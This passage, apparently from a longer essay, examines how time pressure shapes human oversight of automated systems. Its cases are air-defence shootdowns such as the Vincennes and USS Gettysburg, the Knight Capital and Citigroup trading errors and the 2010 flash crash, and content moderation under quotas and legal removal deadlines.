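The mistake has several possible explanations. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on the system in the 1970s, had argued for adding this information but failed to convince his boss. Operators might also have mistaken falling distance for falling altitude. Or they may have looked up the wrong aircraft, because Aegis had apparently given the airliner a new track number and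 reused the old one for a US Navy plane coming in to land on a carrier.

The crew's expectations probably mattered too. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The Navy and Congress concluded that the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. According to Ding, later analyses put more weight on too much information and an awkward display. Both explanations could apply to those four minutes. In terms of detection theory, expecting an attack would reduce the evidence the crew needed before firing, and a confusing display would make it harder to tell an airliner from a fighter.

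Ding notes that the 153-page official report refers to the ship's captain over 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis. He thinks such inquiries tend to neglect design because the officers who conduct them don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. A report by Congress's auditors, published three weeks after the shootdown, criticised the limited testing of Aegis. It was less affected by hindsight because the auditors had done their interviews before the shootdown.

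Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes to show that putting people in charge doesn't prevent such accidents. The Navy trained its sailors to question Aegis, whereas the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the machine. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. At the time of the 2003 shootdowns, two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements. The Army later tested a larger command post for Patriot, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, although the Vincennes had such a centre when it shot down Flight 655.

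There were too few accidents to tell which service had the better approach. Ships and land batteries also face different threats, and a ship has room for a larger team. Still, the comparison suggests that distrusting the machine is of limited use if people then misread its output.

A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote as a sign of this distrust, makes the decision to fire depend partly on the time available. It warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, so if an aircraft doesn't reply, crews should have as many of their own aircraft as possible check on it. But if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under this rule, a crew that gets no reply can investigate if it has ten minutes but may fire if it has only one. A friendly pilot with a broken transponder would therefore be in greater danger if he appeared at short range. The Navy may have thought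 this risk was worth taking to protect a ship full of sailors, but the rule still shows tempo changing how much harm to friendly aircraft an organisation accepts.

### Flight 752 and USS Gettysburg

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Iranian investigators reported that the unit had moved and its crew had not realigned the radar properly, so the aircraft's apparent direction was wrong by about 107 degrees. The operator took the aircraft for a threat, tried and failed to reach his command centre, and fired without the permission he needed. A senior commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which operated the unit, said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

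If this account is accurate, the operator broke a rule requiring him to hold fire, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait had followed a rule under which they could shoot. That makes Flight 752 a more plausible example of an operator's own risk tolerance shifting under pressure. But he also had false evidence from the misaligned radar, and he may have been so sure of an attack that he saw little risk in firing. The Canadian government, which lost many citizens and residents in the crash, criticised the Iranian report for lacking evidence, and the Guards had an interest in how the public saw the operator's decision.

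Nearly five years later, on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The jet was coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, and both aviators ejected and survived. Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles, earlier than the Gettysburg's crew had expected, and the crew mistook the jet for another cruise missile, according to The War Zone's account of the Navy's investigation, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

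As with the Tornado, identification equipment had failed without the crew realising it, but this time the equipment belonged to the side that fired. The sailors on watch did not know that the ship's IFF system was not working, so they could easily have treated the absence of a friendly signal as a warning when it was almost no evidence either way. The data link that shared aircraft positions was also unreliable, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its equipment. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing.

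The crew was poorly prepared as well. The Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but it had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the American air strikes earlier that night. Key members of the crew did not follow the steps that should have prevented the launch. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships.

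The investigators held the captain responsible. They judged his decision wrong in light of all the information available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that he had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team was unable to help him regain it. Only this second finding helps us understand his tolerance for risk, because it concerns what he knew rather than what he could have known. It suggests that he didn't realise how likely he was to hit a friendly jet.

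Soon after the first jet was hit, the crew of a second F/A-18 saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot accelerated and kept a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The Gettysburg's crew had either not heard or ignored calls to cease fire.

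## Trading failures and market records

Nobody could oversee automated trading one order at a time, as an air-defence crew can with missiles. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup, a fault in May 2021 made the bank's software send about 600 orders a second to an exchange. At five seconds per order, the bank would have needed about 3,000 reviewers. Trading firms instead set limits in advance, watch running totals, and keep the power to switch a program off. An overseer's threshold therefore applies to a loss or a position (the amount of a share that the firm holds or owes), not to a single order. She works under a veto default with no fixed end to her decision window, so she can always take longer to find out what is wrong, but the program keeps trading while she does.

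### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one of its systems cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed that morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

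On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code was for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, and it reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, without retesting the function. During the 2012 installation, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked.

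When the market opened, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the reused switch started Power Peg, which kept trading after each customer's order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, and Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought unintentionally and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

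Knight's staff could have caught the fault before it did any harm. Starting at 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The first emails arrived an hour and a half before the market opened, which left plenty of time to fix the server, so time pressure can't explain why staff missed the fault.

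After the opening, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. But their monitoring screen showed no limits, gave no alarms, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, and at that rate they would have passed the limit within the first second. No person could have enforced the limit that quickly, but software could have. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but Knight had not connected this account's limit to anything that blocked orders.

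The SEC gives several reasons why the router kept running. The account mixed trades from different sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and Power Peg then started on those as well.

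The SEC's findings don't include what anyone at Knight thought the delay would cost, but a low estimate could explain much of the delay. Suppose that disconnecting the router would have cost $5 million in lost business, and that ten more minutes of faulty trading would have cost $100 million, roughly the average for that morning. Under the formula for the best threshold, staff should then disconnect if there is more than a 5% chance that the router is at fault. Knight's previous serious error, in October 2011, had cost it about $7.5 million. Someone who expected a loss of that size would wait until the chance reached 40%, even if they disliked losing money just as much. A slow switch-off therefore doesn't show that staff had become more tolerant of risk.

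Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the SEC's first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits (SEC, 2013). The rule relies on people choosing those limits well when they are not in a hurry.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The bank's order system would not sell anything until the trader confirmed the order. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,000, so the basket came to $444 billion.

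The trader checked one field on the screen to confirm the size. The field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price. It showed −58 million, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields showed the correct value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority.

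At 8.56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader chose to override all the soft ones. A second pop-up then gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The table follows the basket from there, using the FCA's figures:

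| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading program rejected orders because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders that had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

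Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. The human checks stopped nothing until the trader noticed the error. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

The trader doesn't appear to have knowingly accepted a large risk. Someone who believes a basket is worth $58 million sees little danger in selling it. The trader dealt with both pop-ups in less than 40 seconds, since the first orders reached the trading program at 40 seconds past 8.56. Reading all 711 warnings would have meant going through 40 screens. Neither regulator mentions a countdown, so the trader could apparently have taken longer, although an unprotected position gives a trader some reason to hurry.

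Earlier warnings may have mattered more than time pressure. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. If, hypothetically, one basket in 10,000 contained a dangerous error, and the pop-up appeared for every dangerous basket and a fifth of the harmless ones, only about one pop-up in 2,000 would signal real danger. A trader who learned to click through would nearly always be right, much like someone habituated to permission prompts. But the text of the warnings was much stronger evidence of danger than the pop-up's appearance, and a trader who clicks through doesn't read it.

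According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a Citigroup internal audit in August 2020 found that nobody monitored overrides of soft blocks in this system. Managers therefore could not have known whether traders were overriding warnings wisely. If they had sampled the overridden warnings and identified which orders were mistakes, they could have estimated both the traders' sensitivity and their threshold.

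Citigroup had also set its limits loosely. The hard block allowed orders of up to $2 billion in a single stock, about 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader had meant to sell. The New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. A block like that would have cancelled the whole order, but the London desk had none.

One loose limit dated from an earlier period of fast markets. A control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15%, which probably prevented many needless suspensions. But nobody reviewed the new limit over the next two years, and in May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. Here a fast market does seem to have raised the amount of risk that an organisation accepted, and the higher tolerance remained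 after the conditions that had justified it ended.

Staff elsewhere in the bank also changed limits without much scrutiny. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients, including 31 increases, without the approval that the bank's policy required. They did not know they needed approval. The changes may have been sensible, but they show that people can sometimes change the limits that restrain them.

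### The firms that withdrew in the flash crash

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, many trading firms responded to a fast market by stopping trading. At about 2.40 p.m. in New York, the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell by 5% in five minutes and then recovered over the next ten. During the recovery, the prices of hundreds of shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny or less, before rebounding.

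The SEC and the American futures regulator, the CFTC, investigated the 2010 flash crash together. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official, describes the investigation and what traders told them. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, using a program with no limit on price or speed. Standing offers to buy had already fallen from about 100,000 contracts that morning to less than 50,000. They dropped to 15,000 by 2:40 and to about 1,000 a few minutes later. But the offers closest to the current price, which traders could see, had stayed steady for most of the afternoon, so an overseer watching only those would have had little reason to worry.

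Over the summer, SEC staff interviewed many of the firms that had stopped trading. The firms said that prices were moving too fast, that they were reaching limits on positions and losses, and that they did not trust their data. The investigators had expected to hear about technical trouble between exchanges instead. The firms couldn't keep trading if the prices were wrong, and they weren't sure they wanted to even if the prices were right. Berman reports that many decided it was more prudent to cut back or stop.

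These people stopped their programs sooner, or kept them off, when the market sped up, which is good evidence that speed doesn't always make overseers more permissive. But they had not necessarily become less tolerant of risk. When prices move ten times as fast, a minute of trading on bad data can cost roughly ten times as much, so someone whose tolerance is unchanged should stop on weaker evidence. Some firms also stopped because they reached limits they had set beforehand, so their stopping doesn't reflect a change in tolerance that afternoon.

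Staying out of the market had also become more costly. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point and down 36% a minute later, then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. Berman calculates that the shares traded in the worst minute would have cost only about $25 million to buy at the 23% discount. He calls this "the deal of the century" and finds it telling that nobody felt confident enough to take it. A firm that trusted its data would have had a strong reason to buy, so I think doubt about the prices explains more of why firms stayed out than a general dislike of risk does.

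Some firms kept trading at first. A group of 17 high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, accounted for 40% to 50% of the money traded in shares that day. In the 15 minutes before 2.45, they went from buying and selling in balance to mostly selling, roughly in line with the rest of the market. Their trading dropped considerably only after 2.45.

Caution at one firm also caused harm elsewhere. Switching off a faulty program usually helps other traders, but in the flash crash many of the programs were working properly, and when they stopped, sellers could find no buyers at sensible prices. Each firm avoided a loss it would have borne itself, while the cost of withdrawing fell mostly on others. Berman compares the result to a stadium in which half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. Many firms had their own automatic pauses, but these started at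 different times and worked in different ways.

### When people step in

Trading logs record times, amounts of money and the order of events far more precisely than air-defence inquiries could. At 9.07 on the morning of the Citigroup error, for example, the trader opened a risk screen to check whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly, and saw a large and growing position in the wrong direction. Cancelling the orders took another three and a half minutes and several attempts. But logs can't show what the trader thought while clicking through the pop-ups, or what they would have accepted on a slower morning.

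Firms probably hold better evidence than regulators publish. Regulators' records mostly cover cases in which people intervened too late, which leaves the same gap as in air-defence inquiries. Each time an overseer switches off a program, the firm can later check whether the program was faulty and what the stop cost. It could also compare how large losses were when people intervened on busy and quiet days.

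Smaller incidents at Citigroup suggest some reasons why people intervene late or in the wrong way. During a fault in May 2021, the exchange noticed a program behaving oddly at 14.27. A support team asked the trading desk for approval and then cancelled the order by 14.45, when the program had generated 1,066,493 orders. The bank's own monitors had no warning because a software bug had disabled the checks that should have raised an alarm. But part of the 18 minutes was also spent getting approval to stop the program, which could keep running without it.

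A deadline led to a different mistake in May 2018. To move its holding from another bank, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff on the electronic trading desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two, and sent an order for 2 million shares just before the closing auction ended. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

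The software had in effect escalated the case to people with only minutes to act. Their alert list didn't rank orders by size or show that these two belonged together, and the trader hadn't told them. With more time, they would probably have found the second alert, so the deadline seems to have limited what they saw. Nothing in the account suggests that they knowingly took the risk of sending only half of the trade.

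Monitoring staff can also notice trouble without connecting it to their own firm. On the morning of the 2022 error, Citigroup's usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it normally watched orders from outside clients. The covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders within about six seconds and did not escalate them. When European markets dropped, its staff phoned other desks and read news services to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

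Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, use 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm to argue that automated markets are prone to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents. These happen in systems whose parts affect one another in unplanned ways and whose steps follow so closely that people have little time to intervene. Knight's failure fits this description well. Reusing a switch, moving a counter and missing a server were each minor, and the attempted repair made things worse because staff did not understand how the parts interacted.

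This is a reason for overseers to switch the system off first and investigate afterwards. Someone who insists on understanding a fault before acting may have to wait a long time in a system of this kind. Min and Borch suggest that trading firms could reduce some of the danger by learning from high-reliability organisations. These organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations, run dangerous technology with few serious accidents, partly because staff treat small anomalies as possible signs of a larger failure. Following this practice at Knight would have required someone to read the emails.

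Newer trading programs may make the switch-off decision harder. Borch's study, based on 213 interviews, compares programs that follow rules written by people with programs that use machine learning. For some machine-learning programs, firms lack insight into how and why the system arrives at its trading rules, which matters most when market conditions change dramatically. An overseer who knows a program's rules can ask whether they still make sense in a crash. If she doesn't know them, she has to rely mostly on results, and a few minutes of losses can't easily distinguish a broken program from a sound one that is temporarily losing money. We expect her to be less sensitive to the difference, although the interviews don't measure this. The problem seems to be growing. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), which introduces Borch's book of the same name, describes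 firms building models that generate trading strategies themselves and can be opaque even to their designers.

Interviews also have weaknesses. The firms that spoke to Berman's colleagues were explaining to a regulator why they had left the market, so they had reason to describe the decision as prudent. They were also recalling events from weeks or months earlier, and a person who had to stop because she hit a limit may remember stopping as her own decision.

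### Trading halts

Exchanges can pause trading for everyone, so that no firm has to decide alone whether to stop. During the flash crash, the Chicago exchange that runs the E-Mini automatically paused trading in it for five seconds, starting at 2:45:28 p.m. This pause takes effect when a rush of selling threatens to push prices too far at once. According to the IFM, a financial education body, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not carry any out.

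The price hit its low for the day at that moment and then recovered. According to a report by the futures trade association FIA, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices also returned to normal quickly, but the number of orders waiting near the current price stayed much lower than before. Traders were again willing to quote ordinary prices, but only for small amounts.

The evidence doesn't show whether the five-second pause in E-Mini futures trading ended the crash. The timing fits, but the exchange's rule pauses trading only after an extreme fall, when a rebound may be likely anyway, and there was only one pause, with nothing to compare it to. Five seconds would also have given a person little time to work out whether the data were right, so programs may have accounted for much of the response. The pause applied only to the futures, and the worst falls in individual shares came later,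 while the E-Mini was recovering.

American regulators then ran a pilot scheme in which exchanges paused trading in any share whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Berman reported in October 2010 that about a dozen shares had been paused and called the scheme a success. These pauses helped regulators see what needed improving, but a dozen cases are too few to show whether prices settled sooner than they would have without a pause.

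Halts can also make traders more nervous. On the day of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange repeatedly interrupted trading in many shares when prices reached certain limits. Firms told investigators that these interruptions had not stopped them from trading elsewhere, but that they saw so many interruptions as a sign of a dangerous market. Halts on one exchange may therefore have encouraged firms to withdraw from others.

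A trading halt gives people time to think, but the prospect of one can also speed up trading beforehand. If a share stops trading after a 10% fall, someone who wants to sell when it is down 8% has to act at once or risk getting stuck. Many such sellers together can push the price down to the limit and cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days, two of which had ended early because of it. Many critics blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt begins, but prices were already falling for other reasons and might have dropped as far without the halt.

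By late 2010, much of the American industry favoured price bands for individual shares, according to Berman. A band blocks trades outside a set range but allows trading to continue within it, so a price can recover without a full halt. Bands would also prevent most trades at absurd prices, such as a penny for a sound company's shares. Berman warned that they leave the underlying problem in place, because a band can't get firms to trade when they doubt their own data.

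## Content moderation quotas and removal deadlines

Trading firms limit running totals because nobody can review every order, but social media companies still ask people to judge posts one at a time, often hundreds a day. A moderator may have to meet a quota of decisions, while the law may require her company to remove an unlawful post within a fixed number of hours. These two kinds of time pressure can lead to opposite mistakes.

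### How a post reaches a moderator

Software first estimates how likely a post is to break the rules. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company may remove a post automatically when a violation is rated nearly certain. It ranks less certain cases for human review by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still lists these three factors. Moderators therefore see mostly doubtful cases, in an order set by software.

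According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), when a moderator becomes free, Meta's system picks a queue that suits her skills, such as the languages she reads, and gives her the highest-value post in it. One measure of a post's importance adds a constant to its predicted future views and multiplies the sum by its severity. If we ignore the constant, an insult with a severity of 1 and 50,000 expected views ranks above a threat with a severity of 20 and 2,000 expected views.

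Posts gather views while they wait for review, and *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) uses those views to measure the harm from delay. These posts stay online by default until someone acts, but a post that software has already removed stays offline unless a person restores it.

Meta also has a queue designed to prevent wrongful removals. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, from 2020 the company ranked most posts in this queue by the risk of removing them by mistake, considering the sensitivity of the account and the severity of the alleged violation and possible penalty. In one case, however, Meta removed a news outlet's post and sent it to a channel for possible mistakes, where nobody reviewed it, partly because of the staff capacity allocated to that market.

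Users can appeal, and in the European Union they can take a case to an outside body. Courthouse News reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, made over 1,500 rulings between November 2024 and August 2025 and sided with users in more than three-quarters of them. Most of these rulings restored a post or account, but some removed abusive content that a platform had left up. The centre overturned half of Facebook's hate speech decisions in cases where it could see the posts. These figures don't measure how often moderators are wrong overall, since people appeal mainly when they think a decision was mistaken.

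### Seconds per post

A 2020 report by Paul Barrett put the workload at 600 to 800 items per moderator per day. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) converts this to about 75 to 100 an hour over an eight-hour shift, which leaves 36 to 48 seconds per item if the moderator takes no breaks. The paper uses the upper figure in its simulation because short text posts are quicker to judge than images or video.

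Some moderators need much longer than others to judge a post. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), the fastest professional moderator averaged 6.6 seconds per post and the slowest 45. A quota of 100 posts an hour would leave the fastest with plenty of time, but the slowest, who could judge only 80 an hour at that speed, would have to rush or fall behind. Labels pointing out what was wrong with a post saved moderators 1.3 seconds on average, while showing them the relevant policy saved no measurable time.

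Even people without a quota may try to clear a queue. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) studied volunteer moderators on Reddit, who can choose what to review first. Some started with reports that might be urgent, but others cared most about dealing with every item, whatever the order.

A quota favours whichever decision is quickest. That may be leaving a post up if moderators must write a reason for each removal, or agreeing to a removal if the software has already filled in the reason.

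An accuracy target is only a partial remedy. If 95% of the posts in a queue are harmless, a moderator who leaves everything up will be right 95% of the time and miss every harmful post. If her employer scores her against an auditor's decisions, she also has a reason to guess what the auditor would decide.

Legal penalties put pressure on the company, and they usually push it towards removal. The table shows which harm each kind of pressure makes more likely:

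| Pressure | Easier or safer choice | Harm that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Quota, with posts online until someone removes them | Leave the post up | A threat or abuse stays online |
| Quota, with posts already removed by software | Confirm the removal | A lawful post is lost |
| Fine for late removal, but none for wrongful removal | Remove the post | A lawful post is lost |

A fine can lead a company to remove posts on weaker evidence, even if it cares just as much about free speech as before. Suppose the company counts removing a lawful post as a loss of 1 and leaving an unlawful one up as a loss of 4. It should then remove a post when the chance that it is unlawful exceeds 20%. If leaving an unlawful post up also brings an expected fine of 45 on the same scale, the threshold falls to 2%. Moderators following the new rule will remove many more lawful posts, though their own risk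 tolerance may not have changed.

### Germany's 24-hour rule

New legal deadlines allow a kind of natural experiment, where researchers compare behaviour before and after a change they did not control. The best-studied case is Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), whose penalties took effect in January 2018. It gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously unlawful posts, and usually seven days to remove other unlawful posts. The networks faced fines of up to €50 million, but only for systematic failures, and the law had no penalty for deleting lawful posts.

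*Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) reports that in the law's first six months, Facebook removed 21.2% of the content that users reported and Twitter removed 10.8%. Critics had expected companies to delete almost anything users reported. The German federal government's official evaluation (Bundesregierung, 2020) covered two years and put the average at about 20%. The government found no sign of over-removal, but said it couldn't tell from the data whether the companies' decisions were right.

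The evaluation's figures for Twitter also show what happened when the number of complaints rose sharply:

| Period | Complaints | Led to removal or blocking | Share of those handled within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2018 | 264,818 | 11% | 98% |
| Second half of 2018 | 256,462 | 9% | 99% |
| First half of 2019 | 503,464 | 9% | 66% |
| Second half of 2019 | 843,527 | 16% | 86% |

When complaints nearly doubled in early 2019, Twitter took longer to handle them but removed the same share of reported posts. If its moderators had responded to the increase by deleting whatever people reported, that share should have gone up. It did rise in the next half-year, when complaints increased again. Moderators may have become more willing to delete, but a larger share of the reported posts may also have been unlawful. We can't tell without an independent check of the posts.

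Companies could also avoid hurried decisions by taking a week over posts that were not obviously unlawful, and longer in some cases where the facts were in dispute. But they disagreed widely about which posts were obviously unlawful. One told the government's expert that 95% of the reported content was, while another said 8.69%.

Most companies checked posts against their own rules before considering German law. Those rules could prohibit posts that were lawful in Germany, so a removal that was wrongful under the law might still be correct under the platform's rules. Echikson and Knodt note that companies had reason to prefer their own rules because this helped them avoid the risk of liability under NetzDG.

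For *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden*, the think tank The Future of Free Speech collected about 1.3 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in the summer of 2023. Lawyers then assessed the comments that disappeared within two weeks. In Germany, the lawyers judged 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments to be legal. Across the whole study, on average, over half of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion.

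These percentages are weak evidence about the deadline. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and the comments counted as legal included spam. In Sweden, where NetzDG did not apply, 94.6% of deleted comments were legal too. On YouTube, comments were deleted more often in Germany than in Sweden or France, but on Facebook they were deleted about half as often in Germany as in France.

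NetzDG appeared to make discussion less hateful. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared Twitter users who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law with other users. The toxicity of the first group's tweets about refugees fell by 19% relative to its earlier average. The number of people using the affected platforms rose by an estimated 8.1%, and there was no sign of more talk about censorship. However, the Twitter data included only tweets still online, so it would have missed any lawful tweets that Twitter had wrongly removed.

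A deadline with heavy fines evidently did not make moderators delete everything that looked dangerous. In February 2020, the Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, reported videos it considered clearly illegal, and YouTube blocked or deleted only 35% of them. The company sometimes blocked one copy of a video and left an identical copy online.

### One hour for terrorist content

Since 2022, public authorities in the EU have been able to order online services to remove terrorist content within one hour. The company doesn't have to decide whether the content is unlawful, because the authority has already done so. The company also can't contest the order before carrying it out. The hour starts when the company receives the order, so it doesn't limit how long the authority can spend judging the content.

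FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, interviewed 62 officials, company staff and other experts for a report published in January 2026. It found that the deadline and the threat of penalties may lead companies, especially small ones, to remove content even if they think the authority is wrong. A company that receives two removal orders within a year may have to take further measures against terrorist content, which gives it a reason to remove doubtful posts before any order arrives. FRA does not claim that its interviews are representative, and they are better evidence of an incentive to remove content than of how often companies remove it wrongly.

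Figures from the Netherlands are somewhat reassuring. The consultancy Ecorys reported in September 2026 that authorities had issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025 and that companies had met the deadline for nearly all of them. It found no evidence of systematic over-removal. Nobody had appealed, but FRA says that people face practical obstacles to challenging a removal and have little incentive to try.

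German police issued 245 orders in 2025, according to heise's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Six drew objections, all of which succeeded. Those six make up 2.4% of the orders, but this share isn't an error rate, because people probably challenged the weakest orders and nobody reviewed the others in the same way.

The police also sent about 30,000 non-binding requests that year, four times as many as in 2023. Companies complied with more than nine in ten. People told FRA that some companies may agree without properly assessing a request because a formal order could follow. The high compliance rate is consistent with that concern, but also with most requests being justified.

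Some companies check removal orders even though they have to obey them. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, says in *EU Terrorist Content Removal Orders* that a staff member reviews each order for accuracy and validity. One reason it gives for checking reports is that journalists may post material that would look like propaganda in another context. Reviewing an order can't prevent the initial removal, but it could help the company spot a mistake worth challenging.

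### New rules in the United States and India

In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images shared without consent. Companies had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for such requests. The next day the regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sent warning letters to a dozen companies, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

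The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. Even a one-in-100 chance of that penalty is an expected loss of $531 for each ignored request. Wrongful removal is much safer for the company because, according to the National Law Review, the law protects the company even if the image turns out to be lawful. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to remove images whenever they are in doubt. Lawmakers may reasonably have wanted that, given how badly victims can suffer while an image spreads. But the rule is only months old, and there is no good evidence yet on how many lawful images companies have removed because of it.

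India's change is closer to the experiment we would want because it shortened an existing deadline. On 10 February 2026, the government cut the time for removing unlawful content after notification from 36 hours to three (Dawn, *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule*, 2026). The limit for intimate images is two hours, according to Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment*, which warns that such short deadlines risk opaque censorship.

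Researchers could compare wrongful removals before and after February 2026, but other rules changed along with the deadline. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes new duties to label AI-generated material and to detect some content proactively. New filters might therefore remove more lawful posts, even if moderators judged notices as carefully as before.

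These legal deadlines limit how long a company has to act on a notice, whereas an air-defence crew may have only seconds to make the decision itself. A moderator who needs 40 seconds for a post can take them under a 36-hour deadline or a three-hour one, and the rest of the time is mostly waiting. But under the shorter deadline, a company can't leave overnight notices for the morning shift. Moderators may have as long per post as before if the company hires enough night staff, but otherwise they will be under pressure to spend less time on each one.

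A deadline can also increase the harm from other posts by delaying their review. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, considers the trade-off between reviewing urgent posts quickly on average and reviewing every post within a promised time. Moderators may have to deal with a notice that is about to expire before an unreported post that is spreading faster. An audit of only the reported posts would miss this harm.

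### What repeated exposure does to judgement

Moderators repeatedly see the same kinds of false and abusive posts. People find a claim more believable after they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens to professional moderators.

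In the first experiment, 199 moderators at the company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. On a six-point scale, repetition raised accuracy ratings by 0.10 points, while true headlines scored 0.66 points higher than false ones.

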